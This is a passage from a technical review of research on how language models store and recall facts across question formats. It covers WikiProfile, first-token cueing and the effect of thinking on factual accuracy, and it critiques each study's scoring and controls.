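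The separation also varied by format. The researchers scored each mask by averaging the share of the target's accuracy that remained, the change in accuracy on other facts and the change in accuracy on other formats. A perfect mask would score zero. One that removed 70% of the target's accuracy and changed accuracy on other facts by 4% and on other formats by 5% would score (0.30 + 0.04 + 0.05)/3 = 0.13. The average score was 0.11 for formats that require recall and 0.21 for those that require recognition. The true-or-false and negative multiple-choice masks were the least separate.

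At first the researchers did not allow two masks for the same fact to share components. When they dropped this rule, the two masks still shared only about 5% of their combined neurons, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers. The masks were therefore mostly distinct, though they overlapped more than expected by chance.

Distinct components don't necessarily hold distinct copies of a fact. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a behavior, from five small models that were copying either common or rare tokens. The circuits looked different but worked about equally well on both kinds of token. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) similarly reports that several circuits could reproduce the same behavior in networks small enough to check every candidate. Neither study involved facts.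 Elhelo and colleagues tested each mask in other formats, but they leave open how many masks exist for one fact in one format. If there are several, the parameters may be redundant, and format may matter less.

The facts were also few and well known. The masks covered between 17 and 51 facts per relation in each of the three main models, and the researchers used only facts that a model answered well in every format. Models may store facts differently when they are obscure, like those in PopQA.

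### The same removals when the model thinks first

Elhelo and colleagues suspected that thinking helps models state facts partly because it uses components tied to several formats. For instance, a model working on a multiple-choice question might first write "The Kharga Oasis is in Egypt" as an ordinary sentence and then choose the matching option. They therefore switched off the same components and compared direct answers with answers given after thinking. These are the losses in accuracy for Gemma-2-9B on the countries of landmarks:

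| Components switched off | Direct answer | Answer after thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Those for the format being tested | 20–72% | 12–30% |
| Those for whichever other format did the most damage | At most 8% | 11–31% |

Thinking offset much of the damage to the tested format but made the model more vulnerable to damage in the other formats. Other models and relations showed similar patterns, which fits the researchers' explanation.

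The masks may account for part of the contrast. The researchers trained them to damage direct answers in one format and spare direct answers in the others, but not to spare answers given after thinking, so some extra damage to those answers is unsurprising. A model that thinks also generates many more tokens with the damaged network, which gives it more opportunities to go wrong. The second row also suggests that the components have uses outside their own format, so the separation is less clean than it appears from the direct answers.

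### One copy that some formats cannot reach

Other research finds that facts can be tied to a format. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that training a model to forget a fact in one form often leaves it largely intact in others. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events of 2024. The model then answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. Across nearly 4,000 fine-tuning runs, question-and-answer pairs were among the most effective training formats and Wikipedia-style articles among the least. These results could mean that a model stores a separate copy of a fact for each format, or that it stores one copy and fails to retrieve it in some formats.

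In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these two explanations in a small model, Pythia-410M. They trained one version on facts about invented countries and capitals in five forms, including statements, questions and commands, and another on the same facts written only as statements. They then trained both versions identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

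Both versions supplied the new capitals more than 99% of the time when given "The capital of X is". When given "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen in training, the version trained on five forms supplied them 97.7% of the time and the other never did. The difference must come from the first stage of training, before either version had seen the new facts.

Jang and colleagues then replaced the failing version's activations at the position just before the answer with those from the statement form. This raised its accuracy on the list form from 0% to 96.3%. Activations from a statement about a different country raised it to 95.1%, and those from statements about currencies to 94.6%. Activations from these unrelated statements could not have supplied the missing capital, so the model must already have stored it. A tester who used only the list form would have concluded that the model knew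 none of these facts.

The experiment used invented facts, and all its forms required recall. It shows that one copy of a fact can be enough to explain a complete failure in one format, but not that it explains every such failure. It also does not explain why Elhelo and colleagues could damage one fact in one format while leaving other facts in that format almost intact.

*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) offers some evidence that recognition and recall share a source. In 60% of the cases where Llama-3.1-8B answered an open question wrongly, it could still reliably pick the right answer from four options. Rana also averaged the activations for all the questions that received each answer, then ranked the possible answers by how close these averages were to the activations during the open question. In four models, the right answer typically ranked first or second when the model could recognize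 it, and between fourth and eighth when it could not. This suggests that the same information was present in both formats but was sometimes too weak to produce the answer. However, guessing from a person's name could produce a similar pattern, because it would help in both formats.

### What a score would cover

If separate stores exist, each quantity in the accuracy formula needs a label for the question format. An MMLU score would be evidence about which facts a model can use to choose among options, and a Natural Questions score would be evidence about which facts it can use to answer short open questions. Neither score could substitute for the other, and their average would not measure the model's knowledge in general. Researchers could still compare two models in one format, but the result would hold only for that format.

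In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much format matters on benchmark questions. They rewrote items from MMLU and five other multiple-choice benchmarks as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. A model counted as solving an item in a format if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. GLM4-9B solved 76.7% of the items in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. A 32-billion-parameter version solved 89.9% and 26.0%, respectively.

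Guessing inflates the higher figures. A model that guessed blindly and independently on true-or-false and four-option questions, and got nothing else right, would still solve about 58% of the items in at least one format. The 12.1% of items solved in every format is more informative. GLM4-9B's lowest score was 24.8%, on fill-in-the-blank questions. If the formats differed only in difficulty, it should have solved nearly all of those items in the other formats too, so the share solved in every format would be near 24.8%. If success in one format were unrelated to success in another, that share would be about 2%. The actual figure is roughly midway between the two, which suggests that the formats draw on some, but not all, of the same things, although lapses in the easier formats would also lower it.

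Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GLM4-9B on multiple-choice questions alone. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.2%, but its fill-in-the-blank accuracy fell from 24.8% to 22.6%, and the share of items it solved in all four formats stayed at 12.1%. When they used the same amount of training data but put 30% of the items into all four formats, that share rose to between 17% and 18%. The multiple-choice score alone would have shown a slightly larger gain from the first kind of training.

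## Are wrong answers missing facts or failed recall?

Grading errors aside, a model that answers a question wrongly either never stored the fact or failed to recall it. A tester can try to find out which by testing the same fact twice, once in conditions that make it as easy as possible to produce and once as an ordinary question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026), a team from the Technion and Google did this with 13 models on a new benchmark, WikiProfile. They concluded that the best models had stored nearly all of the benchmark's facts and that most of these models' errors were failures of recall.

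### How WikiProfile tests storage and recall

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each fact links a subject to an object that the text names later. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money says that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed it with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The band is the subject and Paterson is the object. Six tasks test whether a model has stored and can recall this fact:

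| Task | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article's opening text, cut off just before Paterson's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question with context | The same text, ending in a question about the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, in two wordings | Only the question of which bassist formed Love and Money with the three | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | Only the question of which band Paterson formed with the three | Love and Money |

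Four more tasks repeat the direct and reverse questions as multiple choice, which makes ten per fact.

Each model answered every question eight times with sampling, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. A model passes a task if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of the two tasks with context. It counts as known if the model passes all four closed-book questions, direct and reverse.

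The storage test imitates training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of texts like this one. It is a generous test. Allen-Zhu and Li's first model, which could complete invented biographies but answered only 9.7% of questions about them, would have passed it for nearly every fact. The researchers turned thinking off for the storage test, so that a model could not work out the answer step by step. They tested knowledge with thinking both off and on, which gives five profiles:

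| Profile | Stored? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

For every model, fewer than 0.5% of facts fit none of these profiles because the model knew them without thinking but failed both storage tasks. The test therefore seldom misses a fact the model knows. It is harder to check whether the test counts facts as stored when they are not.

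### Results without thinking

The strongest models in the study, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The last column below shows the share of a model's stored facts that it also knew.

| Model | Stored | Known | Stored but not known | Share of stored facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 25.8% | 74% |
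| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 29.9% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 33.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 35.5% | 61% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.8% | 40.2% | 47% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8% | 23.8% | 40.2% | 37% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.5% | 32.5% | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3% | 1.0% | 13.5% | 6% |

The researchers conclude from the Gemma models that size improves storage more than recall, because the share of facts stored but not known rises from 13.5% to 40.2% as the models get larger. But a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored, and the smallest Gemma had stored very few. The share of stored facts that a model recalls, r, rose from 6% to 47%, so the larger models were much better at both storage and recall. This also counts against the weaker version of the storage view, which holds only if r is about the same for every model.

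Newer models did not always recall more. The share of stored facts that the model could recall fell from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.2, although it rose from 68% to 74% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison puts GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 at a slight disadvantage, because OpenAI trained them to think before answering and the researchers had switched thinking off.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rule

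The headline compares an easy pass mark with a hard one. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks for a fact to count as stored, but all four questions for it to count as known. Suppose that a model passes each of the six tasks with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. Then

stored = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known = 0.9⁴ = 66%.

This model does exactly as well without the context as with it, so it has no recall problem. Yet the gap is still 33 points, about the same as GPT-5's.

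A model that has learned a fact well tends to pass every question about it, so real results are not independent. Among its stored facts, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. If success in one direction were unrelated to success in the other, it would have passed all four for 0.829 × 0.74 = 61%. If it had also failed the reverse questions for every fact whose direct questions it failed, the figure would be 74%. The actual figure is about 65%, so GPT-5 tended to fail on different facts in the two directions. The four-question rule counts both sets of failures.

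Most benchmarks have a single question per fact. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17.1% of its stored facts. If it always failed both together, its failure rate on an average direct question was also 17.1%, and if it never failed both, the rate was half of that. The same reasoning gives a range for reverse questions:

| GPT-5 without thinking | Share of stored facts missed |
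|---|---|
| At least one of the four questions | About 35% |
| At least one of the two reverse questions | 26% |
| At least one of the two direct questions | 17% |
| An average reverse question | 13–26% |
| An average direct question | 9–17% |

So between a quarter and a half of the headline gap remains on ordinary direct questions, which is still a lot of failed recall for a model that had apparently stored the answers.

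Two other checks mostly supported the scoring. When the researchers raised the pass mark from 50% to 99% of answers, the best models still passed the storage test for nearly all facts, so their earlier passes were not due to lucky samples. The researchers also checked for faulty questions, since one is enough to make a fact count as unknown. They removed 43 bad facts by hand, then checked 50 others that three of four leading models had failed and found errors in only three.

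None of 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference in overall success rate between the two wordings of a question. This is limited evidence that wording doesn't matter, because the model can succeed equally often with both wordings while failing on different facts.

### Can a model guess from the context?

The opening text might help a model recall a fact it had stored, as the researchers intended, or it might contain enough clues for the model to guess a fact it had never stored.

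The researchers tried to remove facts that were easy to guess by having Gemini 2.5 Pro check 33,709 candidates, of which it kept 36%. Its instructions ruled out items such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. But the instructions also required the text to point to a single answer, which favors texts with plenty of clues. One acceptable example in the instructions is the horror actor who performs the spoken part of Michael Jackson's "Thriller", Vincent Price. A model that knew nothing about the song might well guess him because he is one of the most famous horror actors.

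The smallest Gemma model passed the storage test for only 14% of the facts, so the texts do not simply give the answers away. But a model like GPT-5 can make much better guesses because it knows far more about horror actors and other subjects. A useful control would be to run the storage test on facts from after a model's training ended, since the model could only guess them.

Even a little guessing would change the conclusion. Averaged over direct questions, failed recall of stored facts lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 8 to 16 points, while facts it had not stored lowered it by about 5. If the context had let GPT-5 correctly guess between 2% and 6% of the facts, and it had then missed them in the closed-book questions, missing facts would account for as many errors as failed recall. Guessing at that rate is quite possible. WikiProfile is therefore good evidence that the best models fail to recall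 many stored facts, but weaker evidence that this is their main problem.

### Rare facts

The researchers ranked articles by page views and compared facts from the least popular fifth with facts from the most popular fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The other leading models showed a similar pattern, and the researchers concluded that models now get rare facts wrong mainly because they fail to recall them.

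The scoring rule has a large effect on this comparison too. If every task succeeded or failed independently, Gemini's storage figures would imply pass rates of 77% and 93% on each storage task, a gap of 16 points. Its recall figures would imply 89% and 96% on each question, a gap of 7 points, so storage would differ more than recall. Full independence is unrealistic, and the true gaps lie somewhere between these and the reported ones, but the reported gaps of 5 and 21 points don't settle whether storage or recall differs more.

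The comparison within stored facts is more reliable, because the same four-question rule applies to both rare and popular facts. It supports the idea that popularity improves recall as well as storage. Guessing could still explain part of the difference, since any rare facts Gemini guessed from the context would count as stored and then lower the recall rate for rare facts.

### The reversal curse

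A model can often answer a question about a fact in one direction but not the other. For example, it may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name the famous band that played its first gig there. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot supply A when given B.

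One explanation is that models learn by predicting text from left to right. A sentence that names Oasis before the Boardwalk trains the model to produce "Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but does not directly train it to produce "Oasis" after "Boardwalk".

On WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models knew fewer stored facts in the reverse direction than in the direct one. The scoring rule can't explain this gap, because a model had to pass both wordings in each direction. Limiting the comparison to stored facts might have favored the direct questions, which have the same answers as the storage tasks, but the gap remained when the researchers included all facts. It also remained when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

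The gap disappeared in multiple choice, where reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. This shows that a failed reverse question is poor evidence of a missing fact. The researchers go further and conclude that models hold the link in both directions and merely fail to recall it in reverse, but the results don't quite show this. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from Oasis and check whether the Boardwalk fits, which requires only the link in its original direction.

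Some of the reverse questions are also unclear. One question is whose activities the FBI's COINTELPRO program tried to subvert by placing an operative in the local Panthers organization. The answer key gives Fred Hampton, a Black Panther leader, but "The Black Panther Party" is a reasonable reply. Multiple-choice options would make it clear that the question is about a person. If many reverse questions were this unclear, they would be harder than direct questions in the closed-book test but not in multiple choice, which is the pattern the researchers found.

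### Giving the model the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, started the model's response with the first token of the right answer, a much smaller hint than a paragraph of Wikipedia, and let the model continue by greedy decoding. They call this First-Token Cueing and compare it to telling someone the first sound of a name on the tip of their tongue.

The first token is important in greedy decoding because the model can't revise it later. Sok and colleagues found that the model was usually most uncertain about this token. In all 16 open models they tested, that uncertainty helped predict whether the answer would be wrong.

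They used questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. For the main results they left out answers that consist of a single token, since the cue would then be the whole answer. A language model graded the responses. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without the cue | Errors corrected by the cue | Right answers spoiled by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
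| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 52% | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62% | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 68% | 44.5% | 4.8% |

The cue corrected between 20% and 50% of the errors in every model, and between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them.

Questions with more than one defensible answer could explain part of the gain, but they are probably not the main reason for it. Roberts and colleagues found many such questions in Natural Questions when they read T5's supposed errors, and the first token shows the model which answer the key contains. But the cue reduced errors most on TriviaQA, where quiz questions usually have one clear answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the total number of errors fell by about 53% on TriviaQA, 32% on Natural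 Questions and 23% on WebQuestions.

### Does the cue bring back a fact or help the model guess?

A more serious problem is that the cue contains information about the answer. Suppose a model doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics. If the cue is that the answer starts with "P", the model can guess Paris, because few other cities that begin with P are likely hosts. The cue would have corrected an error caused by a missing fact rather than failed recall.

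Some results suggest that the cue makes guessing easier. The gain was larger when the first token contained more letters. In a set of questions translated into several languages, the cue raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy by 20 points in English but only 9 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. These differences could also arise because a more informative cue makes a stored fact easier to recall.

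Several simple controls don't resolve whether a correct first token helps the model recall a fact or guess. A random first token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, a plausible but wrong one lowered it by 7 to 15 points in two Llama models, and a neutral opening such as "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference. So the token has to be correct to help, but that would be true in either case.

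The probabilities the model assigned to possible first tokens are more informative. Sok and colleagues listed the most likely first tokens for each question until their probabilities added up to 95%. For 43% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's errors, the list included a token that could start a right answer, and the cue corrected 54% of these errors. Some of these errors look like the "Boston" and "New York" example, in which greedy decoding passes over a good answer. For the other 57% of errors, the list included no such token, yet the cue still corrected 40% of them. Guessing is a particular concern here, because the list gave no sign that the model favored the right answer.

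### The control with wrong starts

In their best control for these cases, Sok and colleagues paired questions from the same benchmark that had the same type of answer, such as a place or a person. They gave each question both its own right first token and its partner's. For example, two questions about host cities, one with the answer Paris and the other London, might each receive "P" and "L". Each token is right for one question and wrong for the other, so if some tokens are easier to continue, the effect cancels out.

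The main comparison used cases in which the model had assigned about equal probability to the right and wrong starts. Its confidence in continuing each one was measured by its average uncertainty over the tokens that followed. If the model were only using the letters to guess an answer of the right type, it should be about as confident after a wrong start as after a right one.

| Model | Questions on which the model was more confident after the right start |
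|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 60.0% |

Chance would be 50%, and with more than a thousand questions per model, these differences are fairly modest but not due to luck. If a model recognized the right start on a share k of the questions and had no preference on the rest, it would be more confident after the right start on k + (1 − k)/2 of them. The rates in the table then correspond to values of k between 20% and 33%, so on most of these questions there is no sign that the model recognized the right start.

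A model can also recognize the right start of an answer without knowing the exact fact. The answers in each pair matched only in broad type. If a question is about a Russian composer, the model may be more confident after the start of a Russian name than after the start of an English one, even if it doesn't know which composer is right. When Sok and colleagues used narrower types, such as cities instead of places, the smaller Llama's preference for right starts was only slightly weaker. But two people of different nationalities could still form a pair, so the control doesn't fully rule out educated guesses.

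Separate evidence indicates that the models had stored many of the facts. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoned before answering, it reached the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. A few of these right answers could also be lucky guesses. Together, the results make it likely that a substantial minority of these models' errors are failures of recall, but the share of errors that the cue corrects does not measure how many.

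### Why models rarely find the right start alone

If a model can often recognize the right start to an answer, researchers might be able to correct its errors without knowing the answer themselves. Sok and colleagues tried this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. For each letter and digit, they took the most likely first token beginning with that character and had the model continue from it, which produced 36 possible answers to each question. They then chose one using only the model's probabilities.

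| Method | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |
| Majority vote over 16 sampled answers | 51.6% |
| Most probable of the 36 answers | 52.2% |
| Beam search, which keeps eight partial answers open at once | 53.0% |
| Credit if any of the 36 answers is right | 64.2% |
| First token of the right answer supplied | 64.9% |

At least one of the 36 answers was right for 64.2% of the questions, nearly as many as the model got right with the cue. But choosing the most probable answer gained only 2.2 points over greedy decoding, less than beam search did.

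On questions where the first character of the model's answer was wrong, the model continued the right character more confidently than a typical alternative 83% of the time, but more confidently than its own wrong character only 40% of the time. Favoring the right character over typical alternatives is therefore not enough to find the answer, because the model must also favor it over the wrong character it originally chose.

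This also limits the gain in benchmark scores from better decoding. The model can produce many of the right answers, but selecting them may require something other than its confidence, such as a document.

### Facts that Wikipedia hardly covers

WikiProfile's high storage rates don't mean that large models have stored 95% of all facts. The benchmark deliberately uses facts that models are likely to have stored, so that even small models can be studied. Even its rare facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which tend to cover the most important things about a subject, and training data usually includes Wikipedia.

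Models do far worse on more obscure facts. In Li's test, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably give both the field of a computer scientist with only 10 to 50 citations and a real detail about them, such as a paper or co-author. The test does not separately check whether a model has stored a fact, so some of these errors could be failures of recall. But little text mentions such people, and a model's parameters can hold only a limited number of facts, so missing facts probably explain a much larger share of the errors here than on WikiProfile.

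The Gemma results show how both sets of findings can be true. Of 2,150 facts, the largest Gemma model had stored but failed to recall 40% and had not stored 24%. The smallest had stored but failed to recall only 13.5% of the same facts and had not stored 86%, evidently because most were too obscure for it. Missing facts would probably also become the more common problem for a much larger model if the facts were obscure enough.

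It is unclear how obscure they would have to be. Running WikiProfile's storage test on facts like Li's would help answer this, but many of those facts don't appear in a well-known text, like a Wikipedia article, that a tester could assume the model had seen in training.

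## How much of a score comes from reasoning?

Models usually score higher when they think before they answer. Part of the gain may come from reasoning, which here means working out an answer from other information. But a question about who wrote a novel leaves almost nothing to work out, so if thinking helps there, it probably helps the model recall the author. MMLU mixes factual questions with ones that take several steps, so its score depends partly on reasoning even when thinking is switched off.

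### The same models with thinking on and off

*Thinking to Recall* tested three models that can run with thinking on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so a difference in accuracy between modes can't come from a difference in stored knowledge. The study used the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions on the four hard-to-guess relations. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode.

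They measured success by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c out of n samples are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 correct answers in 100, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@100 is 100%. Pass@1 is the ordinary accuracy of a single sampled answer, while large values of k show which answers a model can produce at all.

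Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both benchmarks, and the gap often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. Studies of reasoning training in mathematics and programming have usually found gains at small k but not at large k, which suggests that the training mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already reach. But those studies compared a model before and after training, whereas this comparison used the same model with thinking on and off. The researchers conclude that thinking brings out facts that a model would otherwise almost never state.

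The Qwen result needs some caution because the researchers followed the developer's recommended sampling settings, which differ between the two modes. The model could choose only among the most likely tokens that together made up 80% of the probability with thinking off, and 95% with thinking on. A tighter limit tends to produce fewer different answers, which lowers pass@k at large k regardless of what the model has stored. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same settings in both modes.

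Lucky guesses also matter more at large k. A model that guessed evenly among 20 plausible years would be right 5% of the time, but it would almost certainly give the right year at least once in 100 attempts. Thinking also raised single-answer accuracy, which lucky guesses affect much less.

### Replacing the thoughts with filler

Thinking might help simply because the model does more computation before it answers. The network computes activations for each extra token and can use them when processing later tokens. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking on each question with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there.

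| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one answer per question | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The filler contains no facts or reasoning steps, yet it raised accuracy by 5.6 points on one benchmark and 9.7 on the other. To test whether the gain came only from thinking mode, which the model's training may have favored, the researchers inserted "Let me think." only once. The model did consistently worse than with the full-length filler, so the amount of computation also matters. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then shrank.

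In one example, the question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. The model incorrectly answered 2019 with thinking off, and was also wrong when its filler was a single "Let me think." With the full-length filler, it gave the correct year, 2018.

Filler seems to provide most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. The comparison is inexact because the figures for ordinary thinking leave out 25 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions. But whatever the model scored on those questions, filler accounts for at least 60% of the gain on SimpleQA Verified and 75% on EntityQuestions. *Thinking to Recall* instead attributes most of the gain to the content of the thinking, but it bases this on pass@k over the whole range of k up to 100.

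### Supplying only the related facts

To isolate the content, the researchers had a language model list the facts Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned while thinking. They removed anything the question already said, as well as any statement that gave the right answer or the answer Gemini went on to give. They then gave Gemini the remaining facts and asked the question again with thinking off.

The facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. They also worked much better than a meaningless sentence repeated to the same length, so extra computation doesn't explain the whole effect. When the list replaced the model's thinking, with thinking mode on, results on EntityQuestions matched those of ordinary thinking.

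The list could still mention the right answer in another context, which might have helped the model guess. A stricter filter removed every fact that mentioned the answer at all. This reduced the benefit, but the model still did considerably better than with the meaningless text. Even a strictly filtered list may contain hints, because the model may already have settled on an answer during the thinking that produced the list.

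In one question, Gemini had to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, it answered Jitari Malla, and with meaningless text it named the seventh king. With thinking on, it went through the kings in order and reached Birendra, the correct answer. It also answered correctly with thinking off when it had the list of facts, from which the researchers had removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth. One could call this recall, because each king's name helps the model retrieve the next, or reasoning, because the model has to count.

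### Do complex questions gain more?

The researchers found no sign that thinking helped more on complex questions in SimpleQA Verified than on simple ones. They counted a question as complex if the benchmark labels it as requiring reasoning or as having more than one step. If thinking helped mainly by breaking problems into steps, it should have helped most on these questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was not clear that thinking helped on them at all.

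This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Only about a tenth of the questions are complex, so the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped. The measure was also an unusual one that averages the relative gains in pass@k for every k from 1 to 100, weighting each gain in proportion to k. Values of k above 50 therefore get three quarters of the weight, and ordinary single-answer accuracy could improve more on complex questions than on the others without this measure showing it.

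By the same measure, weaker models seem to benefit more from thinking. This is partly because the measure divides the gain by the starting score, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% gain, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%.

### False facts along the way

A model that recalls related facts while thinking can also get them wrong. The researchers used a model with web search to check every fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

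Hard questions could lead a model to both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They plotted accuracy after thinking with false facts against accuracy after thinking with only true ones, and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. They took slopes below 1 as evidence that false facts lower accuracy. But some of the accuracy figures come from as few as ten attempts, and random error in the figures for true facts, on the horizontal axis, would flatten the line even if false facts had no effect.

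A simulation in the same study gives a better estimate of the effect's size. The researchers calculated what accuracy would be if they kept only some of the model's attempts at each question. Keeping attempts that mentioned facts gave 30.2% on SimpleQA Verified and 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Keeping only those whose facts were all true raised this to 31.3% and 59.8%. False facts probably do lower accuracy, but these gains of little more than a point suggest that most of the large gaps above come from differences in how hard the questions were.

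### Thinking and stored facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested separately whether the models had stored the facts, which *Thinking to Recall* did not. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original Wikipedia context. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but did not know without thinking, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. Even with thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed to recall 11% to 12% of all the facts.

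The researchers considered three explanations. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model recall the fact itself.

More variety would make a model right at least once on more questions, but it would not make it right more consistently. In most of the models trained to think, thinking also increased the number of questions answered correctly nearly every time, which counts against variety as the explanation. The larger Gemma 3 models, however, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently.

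The researchers favor recall over inference as the explanation for why thinking helps, because it helped mostly with stored facts and each question involves a single fact. The contrast between stored and unstored facts is weaker evidence than it looks. A model counts as knowing a fact only if it passes all four closed-book questions about it, and GPT-5 had already passed either both direct questions or both reverse ones for about three quarters of the stored facts it did not know. A model would probably have failed in both directions on most facts it had not stored, so thinking would have had to correct more answers. Any general improvement, including better guessing, would therefore help more with stored facts.

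A model may also be able to infer the answer to a question about a single fact. The researchers' own example is the question of which club hosted Oasis's first gig. A model could remember that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and guess the Boardwalk without having stored where the gig took place.

Recall still looks like the main explanation for the recoveries. If inference produced correct answers as often for stored facts as thinking did for unstored ones, it would account for at most half of them. The filler experiment also supports recall, because repeating "Let me think." spells out no inference, though the network could still combine facts internally.

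In percentage points, the gains were largest where models had been weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 21.4 points to 12.5. But the model had been missing more of the rare facts to begin with, and thinking recovered a smaller share of those, about 55% compared with about 73% of the missing popular facts.

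### Measuring the gain from thinking by subject

One can estimate how much of MMLU needs reasoning by checking which subjects' scores improve when a model reasons before answering. Sprague and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind across many tasks and found that chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and logic. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, made the comparison on MMLU with 15 open models. They prompted each model once to answer directly and once to reason first, and grouped the 57 subjects into 13 fields. QwQ 32B, the model in the last column, had special training in reasoning.

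| Field | Average gain, 15 models (points) | Gain for QwQ 32B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Physics | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Chemistry | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| Computer science | 4.4 | 11.5 |
| Philosophy | 1.8 | 19.7 |
| Biology and medicine | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Law | −0.9 | 10.5 |
| History | −1.4 | 4.1 |
| Political science | −3.0 | −1.5 |

Across MMLU, the average gain from thinking was only about 2.4 points. Yang and colleagues attribute accuracy on direct answers to knowledge and the gain from thinking to reasoning. By that standard, most MMLU accuracy comes from knowledge, and reasoning matters mainly in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

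Both halves of that assumption are doubtful. A model can do some reasoning without writing it down, such as dividing 30 basketball players into teams of five, and the method counts this as knowledge. It also counts any help that thinking gives to recall as reasoning. These errors work in opposite directions, so the gain could be larger or smaller than what reasoning actually contributes.

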